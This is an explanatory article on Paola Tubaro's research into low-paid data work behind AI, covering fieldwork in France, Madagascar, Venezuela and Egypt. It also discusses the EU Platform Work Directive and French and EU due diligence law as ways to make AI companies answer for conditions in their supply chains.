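# Paola Tubaro on AI governance, platform work regulation and supply chain accountability

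## Who does the work behind AI, and what Tubaro's research found

Paola Tubaro is a research professor at the CNRS, France's national centre for scientific research, and studies the people whose low-paid labour goes into artificial intelligence (AI). Tubaro trained as an economist and gradually became a sociologist, according to *Professor Paola Tubaro*, a biographical page from the research foundation ISRF. Tubaro also co-founded DiPLab (Digital Platform Labour), a research group at the Institut Polytechnique de Paris. Most of the research is joint work, especially with the sociologist Antonio Casilli, another co-founder of DiPLab. Tubaro was the sole author of *The dual footprint of artificial intelligence* (2025), which considers AI's environmental and social harms together. Tubaro and several co-authors conclude from the fieldwork that employment law alone cannot protect these workers.

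### The three functions of data work

Data work is the low-paid labour of producing, labelling, checking or correcting data for AI systems. "Microwork" is the same labour split into very small paid tasks. Tubaro, Casilli and Coville (2020) surveyed and interviewed workers in France, then divided microwork into three functions in *The trainer, the verifier, the imitator*.

Preparation means making and labelling training data, the examples a system learns from. For voice assistants, French workers recorded themselves reading short sentences aloud or asking about the weather in several ways.

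Verification happens once a product is on the market. A worker whom the researchers call J. spent six months listening to clips, usually three to fifteen seconds long, of people talking to a voice assistant. J. checked the assistant's automatic transcript of each clip and corrected the mistakes.

Impersonation means doing by hand what an AI system is supposed to do. The founders of Julie Desk, a French start-up whose email assistant schedules meetings, answered every request themselves for eight months, before they had any algorithm. This taught them what to automate. In other cases, the customer may never find out. For example, workers in Madagascar were watching the footage from "smart" shop cameras in France.

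Tubaro and colleagues concluded that AI would continue to need all three kinds of human work. Systems need fresh data as circumstances change, products in use need checking, and companies will use people instead of software wherever people cost less. The forecast depended on AI continuing to learn from data and on investors staying enthusiastic, and both conditions still hold.

### France, Madagascar and Venezuela

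*Where does AI come from?* (Tubaro, Casilli and colleagues, 2025) examines, on three continents, how AI companies obtain this labour and how the way they buy it affects the workers. Tubaro and Casilli wrote the paper with Maxime Cornet, Clément Le Ludec and Juana Torres Cierpe.

In France, starting in 2018, the team collected 908 questionnaires from workers on one national platform and held 92 interviews with workers, technology companies and suppliers. In Madagascar, between 2020 and 2022, they collected 294 questionnaires, interviewed 215 people (180 of them workers) and observed four data companies in the capital, Antananarivo. For the Spanish-speaking world, they collected 2,428 questionnaires from workers on two international platforms and interviewed 58 respondents. Venezuela was the main case, and Spain and the rest of Latin America were used for comparison. They also talked to managers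 at three companies in Cairo.

The company that builds or sells an AI system, the lead firm, rarely employs data workers itself. It may use a marketplace platform, a website that matches clients with individuals who earn by the task and whom it treats as independent. The best known is Amazon Mechanical Turk, through which more than 50,000 people labelled the 14 million images of ImageNet, the database behind a celebrated 2012 advance in computer vision. The lead firm may instead hire an outsourcing company, which employs or manages data workers and sells what they produce. Chains of several platforms and subcontractors fall between these two arrangements, and the DiPLab researchers call them "deep labour". One French worker checked a voice assistant for an American lead firm through a Chinese platform. The platform had advertised the job on a Japanese website and left recruitment to a Spanish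 subcontractor, while a contractor in Italy handled day-to-day management.

How lead firms source this work depends largely on the task. Voice recordings need many different speakers and little trust, so a marketplace works well. Workers who verify AI outputs may hear customers' private conversations, and those who impersonate AI know that people are doing the work, which the client would rather not disclose. For these tasks lead firms want training, supervision and discretion, so they accept longer relationships with suppliers.

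Tubaro and colleagues compare their three main cases by their distance from the lead firm and the stability of their tie to it. Distance here includes differences in language, culture and institutions as well as physical distance.

In France, most respondents work alone at home, often with no contact with clients or peers. Slightly over two thirds have another job, because data tasks pay too little and too irregularly to live on. In *Global Inequalities in the Production of Artificial Intelligence*, Casilli, Tubaro and colleagues (2024) found that most of the French workers were women and that more than one in five lived below the poverty line.

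In Madagascar, internet connections cost too much for most people to work from home, so small companies employ staff in offices to carry out contracts, mainly for French clients. The workers get equipment, colleagues and pay comparable to other local outsourcing jobs. But their contracts are often short, and their wages arrive late and lag behind inflation. Casilli and colleagues report that about half of the pay is a bonus that depends on performance metrics.

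Venezuela is also distant and loosely tied. After the currency collapsed, many educated Venezuelans turned to international marketplaces because these pay in dollars. Some solve captchas, the puzzles websites use to tell people from bots, for 0.50 to 1.50 dollars per thousand. A set of selfies for a face recognition dataset pays 3 to 5 dollars, but workers worry about where the pictures will end up. One platform temporarily limited Venezuelans to 10% of the tasks in international projects, partly on the grounds that their work was unsatisfactory. The researchers attributed the quality problems to power cuts, slow connections and old computers.

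### Why an employment contract is not enough

Tubaro and colleagues trace the hardship of data workers to the decision by the supply chain's lead firm to outsource the work. Earlier research had commonly attributed it to the lack of an employment relationship.

The argument is that a lead firm keeps the activities it regards as central and outsources data work as peripheral. The data workers then contribute to profits on which they have no claim. This reasoning is based on relational inequality theory, a sociological account in which pay depends on the claims people can make on an organisation's resources. The lead firm still sets standards and priorities, but it no longer has to manage these workers or answer for their wages. A few large firms buy from many suppliers, who compete on price and pass the pressure down to their workers. Offshoring to poorer countries makes the imbalance worse.

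An employment contract changes less than one might expect in such a chain, because it binds the worker only to the supplier. In Madagascar, the supplier is often a small company in a crowded suburban office, short of money and dependent on fluctuating foreign orders. It does not receive the lead firm's wealth, so it cannot share it with employees. Casilli and colleagues add that French clients control production in Madagascar so closely that few middle-management posts are left for local people. The client has nearly an employer's control but none of the obligations that French law attaches to it. Exclusion from the lead firm's resources therefore hurts data workers whatever their legal status, so reclassification, the legal recognition that a worker treated as self-employed is an employee, can be only part of the remedy.

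The Madagascar fieldwork supports the weaker form of this claim, that a contract is not enough. It also gives reasons to want one, since the Malagasy staff have more predictable earnings than marketplace workers, and most have better wages and social protection than people in the country's informal economy.

It is harder to establish whether exclusion *causes* the low pay. Malagasy data workers earn roughly as much as others in local outsourcing, which would also be expected if the local labour market set their pay. A better test would compare data workers' pay with that of people who do the same tasks on a lead firm's own payroll, but none of the three main cases includes this comparison. Tubaro and colleagues acknowledge that case studies are less suited to testing causal hypotheses, and they rule out strict comparison between countries because their data collection methods varied from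 place to place. Some of the contrast between the countries may come from where the researchers recruited participants, since a questionnaire posted on a platform reaches platform workers and a visit to an office reaches office staff.

### What later studies add

Findings about data work in Egypt depend on where researchers look. In the three-country study, Egypt resembled Madagascar because the researchers had met managers of outsourcing companies. Raymond, Neveux and colleagues (2025), including Casilli and Tubaro, instead went to two marketplace platforms for the DiPLab report *Data Work in Egypt* and collected 639 complete questionnaires in 2024. Egypt evidently has both outsourcing companies and marketplace work, so a country's position on the two axes describes the workers the researchers reached there better than it describes the country.

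The Egyptian respondents earned an average of 1.22 dollars an hour and about 59 dollars a month, against a monthly minimum wage of 147 dollars. Three quarters said they depended on platforms to pay their bills. The monthly gap overstates how poorly the work pays, because respondents spent only 12.3 hours a week on the platforms and their hourly rate was slightly above the national average of 1.01 dollars given in the report. Scarce and unpredictable work seems to be as large a problem as the rate. Earnings varied widely from month to month, and payments arrived late and were reduced by fees.

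Raymond and colleagues write that hourly rates have been frozen since 2018, and that the International Labour Organization (ILO) found an average of 4.43 dollars in developing countries that year. But the Egyptian rate of 1.22 dollars would be a steep fall from that average. The 4.43 figure is also hard to reconcile with the regional averages that Tubaro, Casilli and colleagues (2025) quote from the same ILO research in *The digital labour of artificial intelligence in Latin America*: 4.70 dollars in North America, 3.00 in Europe and Central Asia, and 1.33 in Africa. Compared with the African average, the Egyptian rate has barely changed in six years, before adjusting for inflation.

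The Latin American comparison, written with colleagues in Argentina and Brazil, covers 220 workers in Argentina, 477 in Brazil and 214 in Venezuela. Its design is tighter than that of the three-continent study because the researchers gave essentially the same questionnaire to users of the same platform, Microworkers. They also added a second platform for the Spanish-speaking countries.

| Country | Survey years | Average monthly earnings from data work | Local yardstick |
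|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina | 2021–22 | US$83 | Legal minimum wage: US$174 |
| Brazil | 2023 | US$112 | Respondents' total household income: US$359 |
| Venezuela | 2021–22 | US$70 | Average wage: US$138 |
| Egypt | 2024 | US$59 | Legal minimum wage: US$147 |

All these Latin American workers are far from the lead firm and loosely tied to it, but their situations differ in ways these two axes do not capture. Data work is the main source of income for 75% of the Venezuelans, compared with 31% of the Argentines and 34% of the Brazilians. Most of the Venezuelans spend the money on necessities, while over half of the Argentines save it to hold dollars as the peso loses value. Nearly two thirds of the Brazilian respondents are women, many with children and no adequate main job. The harm a loose tie does to workers depends on what else the local economy offers. This is one reason Tubaro and colleagues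 call for local measures, such as recognition of data workers' skills, as well as global ones.

Much of the Spanish-language fieldwork took place during the pandemic, so the team returned in 2022 to check whether the pandemic had distorted the results. Turnover was high. Lockdowns had drawn people across the region to the platforms in 2021, but a year later only Argentines and Venezuelans still had economic reasons to stay. Posada's *Data Work and Platform Extractivism* (2026), a separate study based on 38 interviews, also ended up focusing on Venezuela. Posada argues that the AI industry's model depends on inequalities of this kind.

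Other evidence suggests that the pattern extends beyond the countries DiPLab has studied, and the group has itself since surveyed microworkers in nine European countries. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (2025) documents precarious conditions across several companies and countries. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, published by the Communications Workers of America, reports complaints from data workers in the United States about low wages, unpaid training and sudden loss of access to work. The publisher is a trade union with a stake in the matter, but the complaints are close to those from Cairo. Distance from the lead firms cannot explain them, because many of those firms have their headquarters in the United States.

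The largest change since the fieldwork is that AI developers now also pay professionals for their judgment. Tubaro and colleagues described data tasks as lower-level, and as adding limited value even where they had grown longer and more complex. Recruiters have since advertised up to $400 an hour for attorneys, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), and doctors and engineers do similar work.

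Part of the reason is technical. A computer can check whether a piece of code runs, so models can learn programming by trial and error, which is called reinforcement learning. No such test exists for a financial analysis or an advertisement, so developers pay professionals to write detailed criteria for good work, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 explains in *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026). In 2020 Tubaro, Casilli and Coville forecast a lasting need for human labour, but they expected reinforcement learning to stay within fields such as games. Their forecast has held up because the method spread much further and the demand for human labour grew with it.

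The same feature describes a writer it calls Katya. She answered an advertisement from the firm Crossing Hurdles for copywriting at $45 an hour or more, and found herself dealing with another company, Mercor, which sells training data and says about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. She agreed to have monitoring software on her computer and never learned who the client was. The project stopped two days after she began, and a few days later a supervisor announced that it was over.

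Katya is one case, and an advertised top rate is weak evidence of typical earnings. Still, professionals like these complicate the argument from exclusion. They work outside the lead firm, as captcha solvers do, yet some earn high fees, presumably because few people can replace them. If so, scarce skills must explain much of the difference in pay. Their insecurity fits the argument better. In *Julián Posada on the People Powering AI and the Platforms Exploiting Them*, a conversation with Hendrix (2026), Posada presents a book that describes gig-style terms spreading to doctors and lawyers. Katya lost her project without notice, even though her rate was higher than workers in Antananarivo or Caracas were getting.

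## The Platform Work Directive and the limits of employee status

Employees can usually count on notice, a minimum wage and sick pay, which most marketplace workers lack. The European Union's Platform Work Directive (*Directive (EU) 2024/2831*) is the main attempt in Europe to extend these rights to people who work through apps and websites. A directive binds governments, which must transpose it (write it into national law). Until they do, a worker generally cannot enforce it against a private company.

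### What the directive requires

Article 5, the best-known provision, creates a presumption of employment. A worker or a representative brings a case and points to facts indicating that the platform directs and controls the work. If the court finds such facts, it treats the contract as an employment relationship unless the platform proves otherwise. The platform carries this burden because it knows how its algorithms assign tasks and set prices, while the worker usually does not. Nobody becomes an employee automatically. The presumption covers only the period from 2 December 2026, and it does not apply in tax, criminal or social security cases unless a member state extends it to them.

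The European Union left the meaning of "direction and control" largely to national law, so the same microworker could be an employee in one country and self-employed in another. Courts must look at how the work is done, including any automated monitoring, regardless of the label in the contract.

Articles 7 to 11 deal with automated management, the use of software to allocate tasks, rate workers or close accounts. Most of these rules protect self-employed people too. A platform must tell workers which data its systems use and how heavily they weigh the main factors. It may not use these systems to process data about workers' emotional state or private conversations. A human must decide whether to suspend or close an account. If the platform refuses to pay for a task, it must give the worker written reasons, and the worker can ask for a review and must get an answer within two weeks. These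 rights to reasons and review exclude "business users", which an earlier EU regulation defines as people who sell to consumers through online platforms. Data workers mostly serve companies, so the exclusion should rarely affect them.

Article 3 concerns intermediaries, companies that stand between the platform and the worker. Member states must give people who work through an intermediary the same protection as those who contract with the platform directly. Where appropriate, they must make the companies jointly liable, so that a worker can claim the whole sum from any of them. This suits deep labour well. The French worker who checked a voice assistant through a chain of contractors could have pursued more than one company. But this liability covers only the chain from the platform down to the worker. The lead firm that orders the work is normally a customer of the platform, and the directive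 does not hold customers responsible for working conditions.

The directive applies wherever the platform has its headquarters, if the work takes place in the EU. To be covered, a platform must also provide its service at least partly by electronic means and at a customer's request, organise paid work by individuals as an essential part of that service, and use automated monitoring or decision-making. The directive's preamble names microwork platforms and gives tagging as an example of their tasks.

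### Where transposition stood at the deadline

France missed the deadline of 2 December 2026. In September, the labour minister, Jean-Pierre Farandou, had warned that the government would miss it and would struggle to finish before the end of the presidential term, according to Boursorama's *Travailleurs des plateformes* (2026) ("Platform workers"). A mission the government set up in February delivered its report on 2 November. The report recommended new rights and more transparency about the algorithms that match workers with jobs, particularly for ride-hailing and delivery, according to *Travailleurs des plateformes* from Vie publique, the official information site.

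Lebert (2026), in *Statut des travailleur·euses de plateforme* ("The status of platform workers"), objects that under the mission's plan workers would have to go to the labour courts to obtain their rights. The directive works through legal proceedings, but it also requires public authorities to act when they suspect that a worker is misclassified. A French law that relied only on individual claims would therefore fall short of it. Left-wing members of parliament have introduced their own transposition bill in the Assemblée nationale, the lower house.

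Only four member states met the deadline, according to Stawiska (2026), in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*. They appear to be Italy, Slovakia, Estonia and Lithuania, the countries listed with Haász (2026), in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* ("Only four countries met the deadline"). The day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, had counted only Italy, Slovakia and Estonia, and found that eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft. On the day itself, the European Commission urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively", according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026). The Commission can take late governments to the EU's Court of Justice, which fined Germany 34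 million euros in 2025 over a different directive.

### The EnCOre project and the workers' panel

The debate about the directive focused mainly on couriers and drivers, but one group of researchers tried to bring data workers into it. Their project, the European Microworkers Communication and Outreach Initiative (EnCOre), ran from March 2023 to April 2024. Miceli, Tubaro, Casilli and three colleagues (2024) report its results in *Who Trains the Data for European Artificial Intelligence?* DiPLab published the report with the Weizenbaum Institute, a German centre for research on digital society, and DAIR, a research institute that studies the harms of AI.

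The team first interviewed seven people, then held six online focus groups with 18 workers in Spain, Germany, Portugal and the United Kingdom. Some worked on marketplace platforms and others for outsourcing companies. In spring 2024 the team also surveyed 577 people in nine EU countries. All seven interviewees and 15 of the 18 focus group participants were migrants, although the team had not sought out migrants. Some participants put up with poor conditions because their visas depended on keeping the job.

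The focus groups also had a political purpose. Participants elected representatives and discussed policy recommendations. Three of the representatives travelled to the European Parliament and, on 22 February 2024, spoke at the Forum on Alternatives to Uberization, a meeting of platform workers' unions, campaigners and politicians in favour of the directive. They said that microworkers are platform workers and that lawmakers should consider their distinct needs. Unlike couriers, they described their main hardship as psychological and had no shared workplace in which to organise. The project's participants wanted higher pay, direct contact with clients and platforms, and a way to challenge withheld payments. They also wanted to know what might happen to personal material such as selfies after they handed it over.

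The directive's preamble settles the point about recognition, though nothing suggests that the panel caused this. The rules on automated management meet the demand about withheld payments and give workers a contact person at the platform, but not at the client. Pay rises would depend on employee status. The data protection rules concern how a platform manages its workers, so they offer little to workers who supply selfies for AI training.

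The Left, a political group in the European Parliament, funded EnCOre, and the French trade union Force Ouvrière helped to fund the wider DiPLab research. Data workers visited the Parliament again in November 2024, weeks after the directive's adoption. EnCOre was thus a campaign as well as a study, but several of its survey results complicate the case for making all these workers employees.

### Three workers under the directive

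N, a member of one of the Spanish focus groups, earns most of her income from platform work. She was once disqualified halfway through a task, and platforms have rejected her work because she answered too quickly. She received no pay for that time and no explanation. Members of the Spanish groups earned between 7 and 9 euros an hour on average, though many tasks paid much less.

Once Spain transposes the directive, N could demand reasons for a rejection and ask for a review. She could also claim to be an employee, and she would have a better chance if ratings and automated checks largely determine which tasks she gets. But Miceli and colleagues report that clients often decide, based on performance scores, whether to accept a task. A platform might then argue that the refusal was the client's decision. Unless Spanish law rules out that argument, the right to an explanation will be of little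 use on a marketplace.

The outsourcing company Telus International employs content moderators in Essen, Germany, who review posts for a single client, Meta. They already have employment contracts, so the presumption of employment adds nothing. They earned 14.40 euros an hour before tax, 2.40 euros above the German minimum wage at the time. If they completed less than 85% of their tasks, they risked lower pay or dismissal. Some said they worked up to 40 hours and were paid for 32. After a colleague killed himself in 2022, the company allowed as much "well-being time" as necessary but kept the targets, which discouraged people from taking it.

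The rights these moderators gain from the directive depend on whether Telus counts as a digital labour platform. Telus organises paid work for a client and monitors that work closely, which suggests that it does. However, the preamble says that platforms play a significant role in matching customers' demand with available workers, and a company with regular staff in an office looks more like an ordinary contractor. DiPLab's sociological definition of a platform includes such firms, but courts do not have to follow it.

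If Telus does count, Article 12 would forbid it to use automated systems in ways that put undue pressure on its workers or endanger their mental health. The workers' representatives could also bring in an expert on automated systems, at the company's expense if it has more than 250 workers in Germany. Otherwise, the moderators must rely on ordinary German labour law and their works council. The council is already seeking more holiday, better pay, professional psychological support from people who do not report to management, and recognition of moderation as skilled work.

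In its resolution of 17 December 2025 on algorithmic management, the European Parliament asked the Commission to propose rules for workplaces in general, which could protect the moderators whether or not their employer is a platform. But a resolution gives workers no enforceable rights, and only the Commission can propose the legislation.

A Venezuelan who labels images at home for a company in Paris gets nothing from the directive, because it applies only to work done in the EU, wherever the platform has its headquarters. An American marketplace would have to explain a rejected task to N, even though a European one would not have to explain the same rejection to the Venezuelan. Nor could Venezuelans use the directive to challenge the quota that one platform imposed on them. A worker in the EU could argue that such a quota restricted their account, and that a human therefore had to make the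 decision and give reasons for it.

An international treaty could reach further. On 12 June 2026 the ILO adopted its first convention on platform work. *Travailleurs des plateformes* (Soumillon, 2026) says it covers 435 million people. The EnCOre report gives the same number as the upper end of a World Bank estimate of *online* workers worldwide, including microworkers. If the figure comes from there, those who cite it assume that the convention covers data workers on marketplaces, though the figure is weak evidence of the treaty's legal scope. The convention also binds only the states that ratify it, so the Venezuelan would need a government willing to ratify it and able to enforce it against a foreign platform.

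### The case for employee status, and against it

The median respondent to the EnCOre survey earned between 20 and 25 euros a month from microwork, or roughly two to four hours' pay at the hourly rates from the Spanish focus groups. Three quarters earned less than 50 euros a month, and platforms were the main source of income for 17%. A student who earns 20 to 25 euros a month would gain little from holiday pay or a notice period, and the paperwork for employing them could cost more than their wages.

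All 577 respondents came from one platform, Prolific, where the researchers posted the questionnaire as a paid task. Prolific caters mainly to academics, and most respondents described their latest task there as a survey or a poll. AI tasks were much more common among the 41% who had also used other platforms. The sample therefore includes many people who do little data work for AI, and it leaves out the employees of outsourcing companies. Students are probably overrepresented too, at 37%, compared with 10% in DiPLab's survey of a French platform in 2018. The low median is more representative of casual Prolific users than of Europe's data workers. Platforms could supply better figures once governments transpose the directive, which will require them to tell authorities and worker representatives how many people work through them and, on request, the average hours and income of those who do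 so regularly.

Platforms can make a reasonable case for self-employment from the same survey. People choose when to work and which tasks to accept, and they can work for competitors. Asked for their main reason for doing microwork, 30% said they could choose their hours and 15% that they preferred or needed to work from home. A third of respondents had a permanent salaried job elsewhere. If each occasional user became an employee, a platform might admit far fewer people, and those it turned away would lose a small but flexible source of income. Some platforms offer voluntary standards instead of employee status. A group of German platforms, including Clickworker, has signed a code in which they promise workers minimum pay, the freedom to refuse tasks and a chance to correct mistakes. Miceli and colleagues reply that such codes cover few workers and that nobody systematically checks whether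 the codes are effective.

The same answers also support the other side. Almost half of the respondents said their main reason for doing platform work was a difficulty in the labour market, usually a low or irregular salary or the lack of another job. About 15% were unemployed, more than twice the rate in the euro area. Miceli and colleagues argue that people often need flexible hours because their other work is fragmented or badly paid, so a preference for flexibility does not show that they are well off. They are less convincing when they suggest that the 59% who use a single platform are economically dependent on it. Someone who earns 20 euros a month on Prolific and has never tried another site may not be very interested in platform work.

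Workers who choose their own hours may still have little say over how the platform measures, ranks and pays for their work. Focus group participants described unpaid time spent searching for tasks, reading long instructions and taking qualification tests. Pay by the task doesn't cover this time, whereas an employer has to pay at least the minimum wage for working time. Employee status would therefore help most where people work long hours for little money, as N does, and the survey's low median is a poor guide to their situation.

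Two court rulings on employee status in 2022 had different outcomes, but they do not contradict each other because they applied different laws to different companies. The criminal chamber of France's highest court, the Cour de cassation, cleared Clic and Walk of concealing employment. The company had as many as 700,000 users, who collected information for brands, for instance by photographing products in shops. In Brazil, a regional labour court in São Paulo ordered Ixia to reclassify its users as employees.

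The French judges reasoned that users could abandon a task at any point and received no instructions or supervision while doing it. In their view, the company's power to check the result and refuse to pay did not by itself make it an employer. Yet N and others complain most about this power to reject finished work without pay. If French courts keep to this reasoning, a microworker may fail to show the "direction and control" that triggers the presumption, even after France transposes the directive. The presumption also does not automatically extend to criminal cases, so a prosecution like the one against Clic and Walk could well end the same way. A worker whose ratings decide which tasks they see, or whose screen a platform monitors, would have a stronger claim before a labour court.

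The rules on automated management avoid much of this difficulty because they apply regardless of the worker's employment status. For the casual majority in the EnCOre survey, a right to know why a platform withheld five euros may be more useful than an employment contract, but the minority who live on their platform income need both.

### Why reclassification alone is "one-sided"

A year after the EnCOre report, Tubaro and colleagues described responses based only on reclassification as "one-sided". They called efforts to reclassify platform workers laudable in many respects, but found that these efforts do not address the different ways companies organise data work, particularly in poorer countries. They recommended a mix of policies, ideally across borders, that would include changes in labour law, regulation of technology, economic development strategies suited to each country, and due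 diligence law.

Tubaro and Casilli signed both texts, each time with different co-authors, and the two positions are compatible. The workers' panel asked lawmakers to include microworkers among the people that platform law protects. The later argument is about how much that protection can do for them. N needs the directive to cover her, but the case of the moderators in Essen shows that a contract can leave serious problems unsolved, as the fieldwork in Madagascar had already shown. The later argument was hardly a change of mind, since Miceli and colleagues had observed in 2024 that the directive does not hold AI producers accountable for the conditions in which people label their data.

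The two aims conflict somewhat in practice. Miceli and colleagues report that European microworkers already face intense competition from French and Spanish speakers in countries with lower wages. If the directive makes European workers more expensive and leaves the cost of everyone else unchanged, lead firms have one more reason to send tasks abroad. Some work will stay in Europe. For example, a company that needs recordings in European Portuguese has to find people who speak it, and most of them live in Portugal. But image labelling can go almost anywhere, so protection for the people who do it in Europe may not last unless the companies that buy the labels also have obligations towards workers elsewhere.

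## Making AI companies answer for their suppliers

Due diligence laws require companies to find, prevent and answer for human rights and environmental harm among their suppliers. France has had such a law since 2017, and the EU adopted one in 2024. Both laws were designed for large multinationals in general and fit the AI industry imperfectly.

### How the proposal developed

In the EnCOre report, published two months before the EU adopted its Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive, Miceli and colleagues, including Tubaro, proposed using the directive to ensure that companies sell AI made with human labour only after a systematic effort to identify and reduce risks in the supply chain. This goes further than the directive, which lets authorities fine a company for poor due diligence but does not take its products off the market.

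The following year, Tubaro and colleagues used the French law as their example in the three-country study. They argued that lead firms should take responsibility for labour law and human rights throughout their supply chains, including abroad and at companies they do not own. Their preference for supranational rules makes sense here, because foreign competitors can undercut French companies if only French companies bear the duty. Tubaro and colleagues add that such laws may need adapting to cover smaller AI start-ups.

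"The dual footprint", which Tubaro wrote alone, contains the fullest justification. Tubaro argues that because AI producers create the demand for minerals and data work, they should bear responsibility for the effects, most of which occur elsewhere. At present, other people pay part of the cost of data work, which Tubaro calls free-riding. Many young data workers in Antananarivo live with their parents because their wages are too low, and many Argentines rely on a main job for social protection while they label data on the side. Tubaro recommends applying the French and German laws to working conditions and environmental damage, perhaps with some adjustment for the sector.

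The free-riding argument is persuasive about who pays, but it is not specific to AI. Other outsourcing jobs in Antananarivo pay about the same, so call centres presumably rely on their workers' parents too. That is a reason for a general supply chain law like France's.

### The French duty of vigilance

The 2017 law applies to companies that, for two years in a row, have at least 5,000 employees including those of their subsidiaries in France, or at least 10,000 including those of all their subsidiaries. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel (2025), it covers more than 270 companies.

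Each of these companies must publish and carry out a vigilance plan to prevent serious harm to human rights, fundamental freedoms, health and safety, and the environment. The plan begins with a risk map that identifies and ranks the dangers. It must also provide for regular checks on subsidiaries and suppliers, action to reduce the risks, a complaints channel set up in consultation with the company's trade unions, and a way to monitor whether these measures work.

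The plan has to cover the companies that the parent controls. It also has to cover subcontractors and suppliers with which the parent has an "established commercial relationship", as far as their work is connected with that relationship. The original bill covered suppliers over which the company had a decisive influence. The sponsors of an amendment in the Assemblée nationale pointed out that this would have excluded Rana Plaza, the building in Bangladesh that collapsed in 2013, killing more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. No single client has a decisive influence over a factory that supplies many international brands, or over a data company with several French clients. The new wording requires only a lasting relationship. A later report from the Assemblée nationale describes the term "established commercial relationship" as deliberately broad, but warns that courts may interpret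 it differently.

Anyone with a legal interest in the matter can send the company a formal notice. If the company does not comply within three months, a court can order it to do so and impose a penalty for delay. Victims can also claim damages for harm that a proper plan would have avoided.

The courts have concentrated on the risk map. In December 2023 the Paris court issued an order against the postal group La Poste over its plan, and the appeal court upheld it in June 2025. The first award of damages came on 12 March 2026, against the parent company of the cosmetics group Yves Rocher, whose Turkish subsidiary had dismissed workers in 2018 after they joined a union. As Bright, da Graça Pires and Jouen explain in *The Yves Rocher Judgment*, the company's plans for 2017 and 2018 covered suppliers but not subsidiaries, although a 2012 audit had noted that Turkish companies tended to obstruct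 unions. The court found that the parent could have prevented the dismissals if it had taken this risk into account. Its later steps, including an audit and a settlement, did not excuse the failure.

Yves Rocher argued that Turkish law should govern the claim, but the court applied French law even though the harm had occurred in Turkey. This is encouraging for anyone who might bring a case from Madagascar. However, the court turned away 72 of the 81 workers because they had already accepted a settlement. According to the press release of the Tribunal judiciaire de Paris, *Jugement du 12 mars 2026 dans l'affaire dite « Yves Rocher »* (2026), the former employees received 8,000 euros in total and their union 40,000. Bright and colleagues instead report 8,000 euros for each of six workers. Either amount is trivial for a multinational, so the case matters mainly as a precedent.

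In June 2026 the same court, the Tribunal judiciaire de Paris, ruled in its *Jugement du 25 juin 2026* (2026) that the law also covers climate risks. It gave TotalEnergies six months to include indirect emissions in its plan, and the company has appealed, according to Debevoise's *French Duty of Vigilance Law* (2026). The judges were evidently willing to look well beyond a company's own premises. But Yves Rocher controlled the Turkish factory, and it would be harder to prove that a poor plan caused harm at a supplier the buyer does not own.

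### The cameras watched from Antananarivo

Tubaro and colleagues describe how people on the outskirts of Antananarivo watched footage from "smart" cameras in some French retail chains and spotted suspected shoplifters. The cameras were supposed to do this automatically and alert the security staff. The supply chain runs from a retailer to a camera company to a Malagasy supplier. This example assumes that the retailer has 20,000 employees in France, the camera company has 50 employees and the supplier has 100.

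The retailer would owe a duty of vigilance. The camera company is its supplier, and a contract that had lasted several years would probably count as an established relationship, so the retailer would have to look for serious risks in the camera company's work for its shops. It is less clear whether the duty would extend to the Malagasy company, with which the retailer has no contract. On a broad reading it would, because the people in Antananarivo perform the service the retailer is paying for. A stricter court might limit the duty to direct suppliers.

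The retailer might also have a defence, because the law requires it to take suitable precautions but does not make it liable for every harm. If the retailer believed that software was detecting the thieves, it had little reason to look for workers in Madagascar. This defence is weaker now that researchers have published the case, since a careful buyer would ask whether anyone is watching the footage. The judgment against Yves Rocher depended largely on what the parent company already knew.

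The camera company is the lead firm because it sells the AI system. It chose the Malagasy supplier and knows who watches the screens. But with 50 employees, it has no duties under the vigilance law. If it belonged to a large French group, the parent's vigilance plan would have to cover it and its established suppliers. The Malagasy supplier has no duty of vigilance either, but as the employer it must obey Malagasy labour law and pay its staff out of whatever the camera company pays it.

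The French law thus places the duty on the retailer, which knows the least about the work. This is a strong reason to adapt the law to start-ups, which Tubaro and colleagues propose without saying how. A company with 50 employees could not run a multinational's auditing programme, but it could assess the risks at its only supplier in Antananarivo at little cost, since it already deals with that supplier every day.

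Even a well-adapted law might not address what troubles these workers most. The French law covers only serious harm. Dismissal for joining a union qualifies, as the Yves Rocher case showed, but short contracts, late wages and pay that lags behind inflation may not. The workers would also need good evidence. The Paris court rejected the Turkish workers' claims about health and safety and about discrimination against women because they had too little evidence. A retailer could therefore comply with the law while the people watching its cameras earned no more than before.

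### The EU directive before and after the cuts

The EU's directive imposes similar duties on companies across all member states. It expressly includes indirect business partners, so it would cover the Malagasy supplier more clearly than the French law does, if shop security counts as part of the retailer's "chain of activities". But in February 2026, before any company had to comply, the EU cut the directive back to reduce the burden on business.

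| | As adopted in 2024 | As amended in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU companies covered | More than 1,000 employees and €450 million in worldwide turnover | More than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in worldwide turnover |
| Non-EU companies covered | More than €450 million in EU turnover | More than €1.5 billion in EU turnover |
| Liability to victims | EU-wide rules | Mainly national law |
| Upper limit on fines | At least 5% of worldwide turnover | 3% of worldwide turnover |
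| Deadline for national laws | 26 July 2026 | 26 July 2028 |
| Companies must comply | In stages from 2027 | From 26 July 2029 |

The changes reduced the directive's scope by 70%, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. It cites SOMO, a Dutch research organisation, which counted 2,907 companies that still meet the thresholds. They belong to 1,447 corporate groups, a third of which are headquartered outside the EU.

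A headcount threshold works poorly for the AI industry because a developer can have high sales with few employees. A European company with 2,000 staff and several billion euros in sales is exempt, but an American company with as many staff and the same sales in the EU has to comply, because only the turnover threshold applies to foreign companies.

Without EU-wide liability rules, a data worker's chance of compensation depends largely on the country where the buyer is based. If national law makes a company liable, the victim has a right to full compensation. France already has a liability rule and can keep it. But the amendment allows governments to narrow their older due diligence laws to match the directive, so the French and German laws could end up covering fewer companies than they do now.

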